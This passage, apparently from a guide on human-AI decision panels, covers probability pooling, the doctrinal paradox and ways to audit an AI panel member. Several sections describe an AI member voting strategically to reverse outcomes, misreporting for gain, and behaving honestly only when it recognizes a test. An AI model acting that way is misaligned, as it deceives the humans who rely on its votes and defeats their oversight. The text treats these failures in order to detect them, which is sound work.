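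Geometric pooling is also too cautious when the members have separate evidence. If two members start from even odds and each reaches 0.9 from a different trial, their combined evidence supports about 0.99, but a geometric or ordinary average stays at 0.9. For this case, Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the probabilities without first raising them to fractional powers as geometric pooling does. This method is dangerously overconfident when the members share the same evidence. If five members read one trial report and each says 0.7, multiplicative pooling gives about 0.99 when the right answer is 0.7.

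A mixed panel often has both shared and private information, because everyone reads the file but only the AI member has searched thousands of past cases. Dietrich proves in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that no rule for combining members' probabilities can always update correctly on both kinds if some of the information lies outside the propositions to which the panel assigns probabilities. The panel can reduce this problem by having the AI member share what it found before anyone reports a probability.

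A panel's yes-or-no decisions may not show which pooling rule it used. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, compare rules on two reports, 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging gives 0.55, geometric pooling 0.57 and multiplicative pooling 0.63. All three exceed 0.5, so the rules give the same verdict at that threshold, but at a threshold of 0.6 only multiplicative pooling gives a yes.

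#### Updating from the premises

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, study panels that first combine members' probabilities for the premises, then use the results and an estimate of how the premises are correlated to derive the other probabilities. If the premises are suitably connected, a panel that treats each premise separately and respects unanimity must again use weighted averaging, with the same weights for every premise.

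If every panel member considers effectiveness and safety independent and a trial settles that the device is effective, nobody's probability for safety changes, so the panel can update and average in either order. The order can matter when evidence about a premise is inconclusive. Suppose a human gives safety a probability of 0.2 and an AI member gives it 0.8, and a test gives a result that is four times as likely for a safe device as for an unsafe one. Updating each probability and then averaging gives 0.72, while averaging first and then updating gives 0.80.

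### Asking the AI member for a probability or a verdict

Wang and Kim suggest that members should report probabilities when a question has an objective chance, and that a group should state its conclusion as yes or no when the conclusion guides action. For an AI member, how the panel uses the probability also matters.

A probability is more useful when the AI member advises. The humans can see whether the AI member is 55% or 99% sure, weigh how harmful each mistake would be, and revise the number when new trial results arrive. Probabilities work best for questions such as "Will more than 1% of these devices fail within a year?", where later events show whether the AI member's probabilities were accurate. They are less informative for questions such as "Is a 1% failure rate acceptable?", because 0.6 may express doubt about the facts or about the standard.

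A verdict is safer from exaggeration when the panel counts the AI member's answer as one vote. If each member's probability becomes a vote at a threshold of one half, reports of 0.6 and 1.0 both count as one "yes". In the earlier case, the four humans at 0.4 would outvote the AI member however much it exaggerated. If the panel wants a probability on a single question, it can get the same protection by using the median of all the members' reports.

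The panel can also ask for both a probability and a vote, publishing the AI member's probability and counting only the vote that follows from it. It then has to decide which probabilities to convert into votes. Suppose an AI member gives the device a 0.7 probability of being effective and a 0.7 probability of being safe, and treats the two as independent. The probability that the device is both is then only 0.49. If the panel converts all three numbers at a threshold of one half, the AI member's votes are "effective, safe, refuse", which is inconsistent. The panel should therefore convert only the probabilities for the premises under the premise-based procedure, and only the probability for the conclusion under the conclusion-based procedure. The same probabilities would then produce a vote for approval under the first procedure and against it under the second.

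## Testing a procedure and auditing it in use

A panel can test a voting rule before adopting it by applying the rule to every profile its members could submit. On a short agenda, a computer does this almost instantly:

1. List the judgment sets that the connection rule permits.
2. Form every profile by giving each member one of these sets.
3. Apply the rule to each profile. Note contradictions, missing decisions and verdicts that overrule a human majority.
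4. In each profile, replace each member's ballot with every other permitted one. Note when this brings the panel's conclusion into line with the member's own.

If each member holds one of four permitted sets, five members can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 profiles, and a board of eight can produce 65,536. If the rule treats all members alike, only the number of members holding each set matters, which leaves 56 cases for the five-member device panel.

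### Two counts for the device panel

Majority voting produces a contradiction when at least three members accept effectiveness, at least three accept safety and at most two accept both. Only four of the 56 cases meet these conditions.

| Accept both | Only effective | Only safe | Neither | Profiles | Members who could reverse an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
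| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 4 |

The fifth column shows the number of ways to distribute these ballots among named members. For the first row, this is 5!/(2! × 1! × 1! × 1!) = 60. The total is 150 profiles out of 1,024, or 14.6%.

The last column applies to the premise-based procedure, which approves the device in all 150 profiles. A member who accepts only one premise can reverse the approval by falsely rejecting that premise if exactly three members accept it. The table contains 60 × 2 + 30 + 30 + 30 × 4 = 300 such opportunities. The procedure treats the five members alike, so the AI member has 60 of these opportunities, each in a different profile, which means it can reverse the approval in 5.9% of all profiles.

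A direct count gives the same answer. Suppose the AI member accepts only safety. It can reverse an approval if at least three humans accept effectiveness, which happens in 5 of 16 patterns of human votes, and exactly two accept safety, which happens in 6 of 16. That makes 5 × 6 = 30 profiles. By symmetry, there are another 30 when the AI member accepts only effectiveness.

On this panel, a member can get the outcome they prefer by lying only where majority voting would contradict itself. On a larger panel, majority voting can contradict itself without giving any single member that power. If three of seven members accept both premises, two accept only effectiveness and two accept only safety, a majority accepts each premise but only three members accept both. Each premise has five votes, so no single member can defeat it by lying.

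### How often contradictions arise in practice

Both percentages are calculated as if all profiles were equally likely, but there is no reason to expect that in real panels. The next table is instead based on each member being right about each premise 70% of the time, with independent errors.

| Assumption | Majority contradicts itself | AI member can reverse the conclusion by lying |
|---|---|---|
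| All profiles equally likely | 14.6% | 5.9% |
| Device effective and safe | 21.9% | 7.2% |
| Device has only one of the two qualities | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Device has neither | 2.0% | 0.9% |

So a panel that mostly sees good devices should expect about ten times as many contradictions as one that mostly sees hopeless ones.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives the general formula, which yields the same 14.6% for five members. When all judgment sets are equally likely, the figure is 9.4% for three members and 21.6% for eleven. List also tries seven unequal distributions. For three members, six of these distributions give between 9.7% and 13.2%. The seventh, in which almost nobody rejects both premises, gives 21.6% for three members and 62% for eleven. The calculation assumes that members judge independently. List adds that contradictions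 become much rarer when each member tends to be right about both premises or wrong about both.

Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, allow members' underlying views to be correlated in any way and add independent noise. They prove that, as the group grows, the chance of a contradiction is zero, shrinks at one of two rates, or doesn't shrink at all, depending on the views and the rule. We can conclude little from this about a panel of five. They also explain that real data are scarce because courts and similar bodies decide few cases and keep their deliberations private.

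The best records come from the US Supreme Court. Cohen (2010) reports in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* that scholars had found up to twenty contradictions in the Court's history. In one, the Court voted five to four to strike down a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices thought the law took property unlawfully, one thought it violated due process, and four thought it did neither. The law was therefore struck down even though five justices rejected the first objection and eight rejected the second. The count of eight is open to interpretation, because four of those justices wrote that they didn't need to decide the due process question.

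Cohen identifies eleven more cases in which a justice's wish to overrule a precedent helped produce the contradiction. In nine of them, the parties hadn't asked the Court to reconsider the precedent. Members of a panel can likewise add a question the designer never tested, so the panel should rerun the test whenever its agenda changes.

*The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law* (Chilton and Tingley, 2012) cites John Rogers's estimate that the voting method would have changed the result in twenty or thirty Supreme Court cases. That is a tiny share of the thousands the Court has decided, but it isn't comparable with 14.6% because many cases depend on one issue, and the justices vote on the outcome without a separate vote on each issue. A panel that records every member's vote on every premise will soon have better data on its own decisions.

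### Recounting without the AI member

After each decision, the panel can reapply its rule without the AI member's ballot, and then with each other ballot the AI member could have cast. In the running example, the humans split two to two on safety and on approval, so the record would show that the AI member was pivotal on those questions but not on effectiveness.

Recounting without a ballot can give a different result from recounting with that ballot changed. If five humans favour a proposal by three to two and the AI member also votes "yes", removing the AI's vote doesn't change the outcome, but switching it to "no" produces a tie, which defeats the proposal. The record should include both recounts.

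For comparison, if the four humans on the device panel vote at random, changing the AI member's ballot could alter the premise-based decision in 96 of 256 cases, or 37.5%. These are the cases where at least two humans vote for each premise and exactly two vote for at least one of them. A much lower rate means the humans usually agree. They may agree because they read the evidence the same way or because they all copied the AI member, and an auditor can't determine which by recounting the final ballots.

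Samruk-Kazyna doesn't publish how its directors vote, so only the board could do this recount for SKAI.

### Comparing votes with reasons and first ballots

Someone who hasn't seen the AI member's votes can check its reasons by reading what it wrote about each premise and noting which answer the reasons support. If the AI member voted "no" on safety but its reasons mention no hazard, the panel should ask why.

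A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three language models 500 hard questions drawn from split decisions of US appeals courts and asked each question 20 times. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties found none of the legal analysis unsound. The models had weighed the arguments differently each time, so a good argument for a vote doesn't show that the AI member would cast the same vote again.

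The panel should also keep each human's sealed first ballot beside the final one and compute the decision separately from each set. In the earlier case where H3 adopts the AI member's view, the two results would differ. A short note of what changed H3's mind, such as a page in the trial report, helps show whether H3 was persuaded by evidence or deferred to the AI member.

### Asking the same question again

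A vote on whether a device is safe should not depend on how the question is phrased. The panel can test this on past files:

1. Ask the AI member the original question several times, each time in a new session.
2. Reword the question without changing its meaning, and have people confirm that the meaning is the same.
3. Change the order of the questions, the evidence or the possible answers.
4. Change the apparent stakes, for example by describing the file as a training exercise or the decision as urgent.
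5. Compare the changes in steps 2 to 4 with those in step 1.

Step 1 matters because language models can change their answers even when nothing else changes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models from 2024 on questions that had divided real judges, with the models' randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 still gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of answers to 80 prompts, ten times each. One model gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the items, and the other did so on 76% to 82%, depending on which answer came first.

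#### Rewording the question

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 language models as judges of text. They asked about each item twice in one wording and twice in another, then subtracted the models' ordinary inconsistency from the effect of rewording. On average, rewording lowered agreement by these amounts:

| Task | Agreement lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
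| Say whether a statement is factually correct | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

After allowing for similarities between models from the same developer, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only the first two effects clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold they had set for practical importance. The factual task is the closest to a panel's vote on a premise. On that task, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points and Llama 4 Scout lost 10.2. The much larger loss on ratings suggests that a panel will get steadier answers by asking "Is the failure rate below 1%?" than by asking "How safe is the device, from 1 to 5?"

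The wording of the written test that a panel's AI member applies can also affect its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked models whether the recorded behaviour of AI agents complied with a safety policy. They then rewrote the policy, and three people checked that its meaning hadn't changed. For four smaller models, the rewrites reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts on top of the models' ordinary inconsistency. For three of them, moving an exception to the front of the policy had the largest effect. Between 18% and 43% of the reversals occurred in clear cases. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reversals beyond its ordinary inconsistency under these rewrites, but 31% of its reversals were still in clear cases, so a stronger model doesn't fully solve the problem.

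Asking for reasons first can also change verdicts. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen 3.5 model judged the same conversations under two sets of instructions, one of which required it to give evidence and a rationale before its verdict. The verdicts matched in 275 of 299 cases (92.0%). The 24 mismatches include any caused by the model's ordinary inconsistency.

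#### Order, other people's opinions and stakes

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured which changes to a prompt make AI judges alter their verdicts. Compared with adding a neutral note, changing the position of the answers made the odds of a different verdict 4.7 times as high. Adding a bandwagon cue, which suggests that other people prefer one answer, had an effect of the same size. The bandwagon result is another reason to hide the human votes from the AI member until it has voted.

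Some results are more reassuring. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) told small models to judge in different roles, such as a strict, lenient or safety-minded evaluator. The best models' accuracy varied by at most 0.55% across these roles. But the tasks supplied a reference answer, and accuracy can stay the same when changes in individual verdicts cancel out.

Varying the apparent stakes works best as a test when the question is a narrow factual one. If the AI member concludes that a device's failure rate is below 1% in a training exercise but not in an urgent application with the same data, something is wrong. If it changes its answer on whether the device is "safe", however, it may reasonably be accepting less risk because more patients are exposed.

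#### What instability does to the panel

A change in the AI member's vote changes the panel's finding only when the humans are tied. If rewording changes the AI member's vote on safety in 6% of cases, and the humans tie on safety in 37.5%, the finding changes in about 2% of cases, assuming the two are independent. The true figure could be higher, because rewording probably changes the AI member's vote more often in cases that divide the humans.

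Repeating the question and taking the most common answer reduces random variation but doesn't remove the effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Yagubyan that repeated each evaluation 50 times. Equivalent wordings still changed the most common answer in a quarter of cases. The panel should fix the wording and the number of runs in advance so that whoever runs the system can't repeat the question until they get a convenient answer.

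### When the AI member may recognize a test

Recent language models show signs of recognizing when someone is evaluating them. An AI member that votes honestly in tests might therefore vote differently on a real application, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of honest voting in use than it appears.

Suppose the panel thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI member would misreport for gain. A test catches such a system 60% of the time if the system doesn't recognize the test, and an honest system always passes. After a pass, the chance that the AI member is dishonest falls to 9%. If a dishonest system recognizes half of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls only to 15%. If it recognizes all of them, the chance stays at 20% after a pass.

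The panel can make tests harder for the AI member to recognize by using real past files in their usual format and running each version in a separate session. It can also rerun live cases after the AI member has cast its sealed ballot. Even then, the AI member may recognize a test from an invented deadline or an oddly worded question. Votes in real cases are better evidence when the outcome, such as a device's failure rate, later becomes known, but they take longer to collect.

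### Signs of failure in the records

Each of the four main failures leaves a sign in the records, but every sign also has innocent explanations.

| Failure | Sign | What else could explain it | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The panel accepts both premises and refuses the device, or two of its decisions conflict | A clerical error, a human veto, new evidence or a changed connection rule | Recompute the verdict from the ballots and the rule in force that day |
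| Strategic vote | The AI member's votes on a premise differ from its answers when asked about that premise alone, mostly when it is pivotal and in the direction of the outcome it favours | Close cases are harder, so its answers vary more | Random changes should go both ways |
| Nominal human authority | Humans often switch to the AI member's answer and rarely away from it | The AI member found good evidence | Check how often they switch when it is wrong |
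| Duplicate AI votes | Two AI members nearly always agree | The cases are easy, or both systems are accurate | Check whether they make the same mistakes |

The contradiction is the easiest to find, but it never appears in the verdicts of a panel that uses the premise-based procedure. To find one, the panel also has to ask for each member's view of the conclusion, or derive that view from the member's votes on the premises.

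A strategic vote is much harder to detect. When the AI member falsely rejects safety on the original device panel, its ballot becomes no-no-no, the same ballot H4 honestly submitted. If all profiles are equally likely, an honest AI member submits that ballot 25% of the time, and one that uses it to lie at all 60 opportunities submits it 31% of the time. The panel would need about 450 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test. Comparing the ballots with answers to separate questions could reveal the pattern sooner. An AI member that settles on a verdict first and fits its answers to it would also err in one direction, but it would do so whether or not it was pivotal.

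In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests, pairs of models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, while each model agreed with the actual court on only 46% to 54%. Similar training could explain why the models agreed with each other, and if so, they would be a poor combination for one panel. But all three had also read the same summaries, written by another AI system, and the summaries may have favoured one side. A panel whose AI members work from a shared summary can check whether the summary has this effect by giving each of them the original file.
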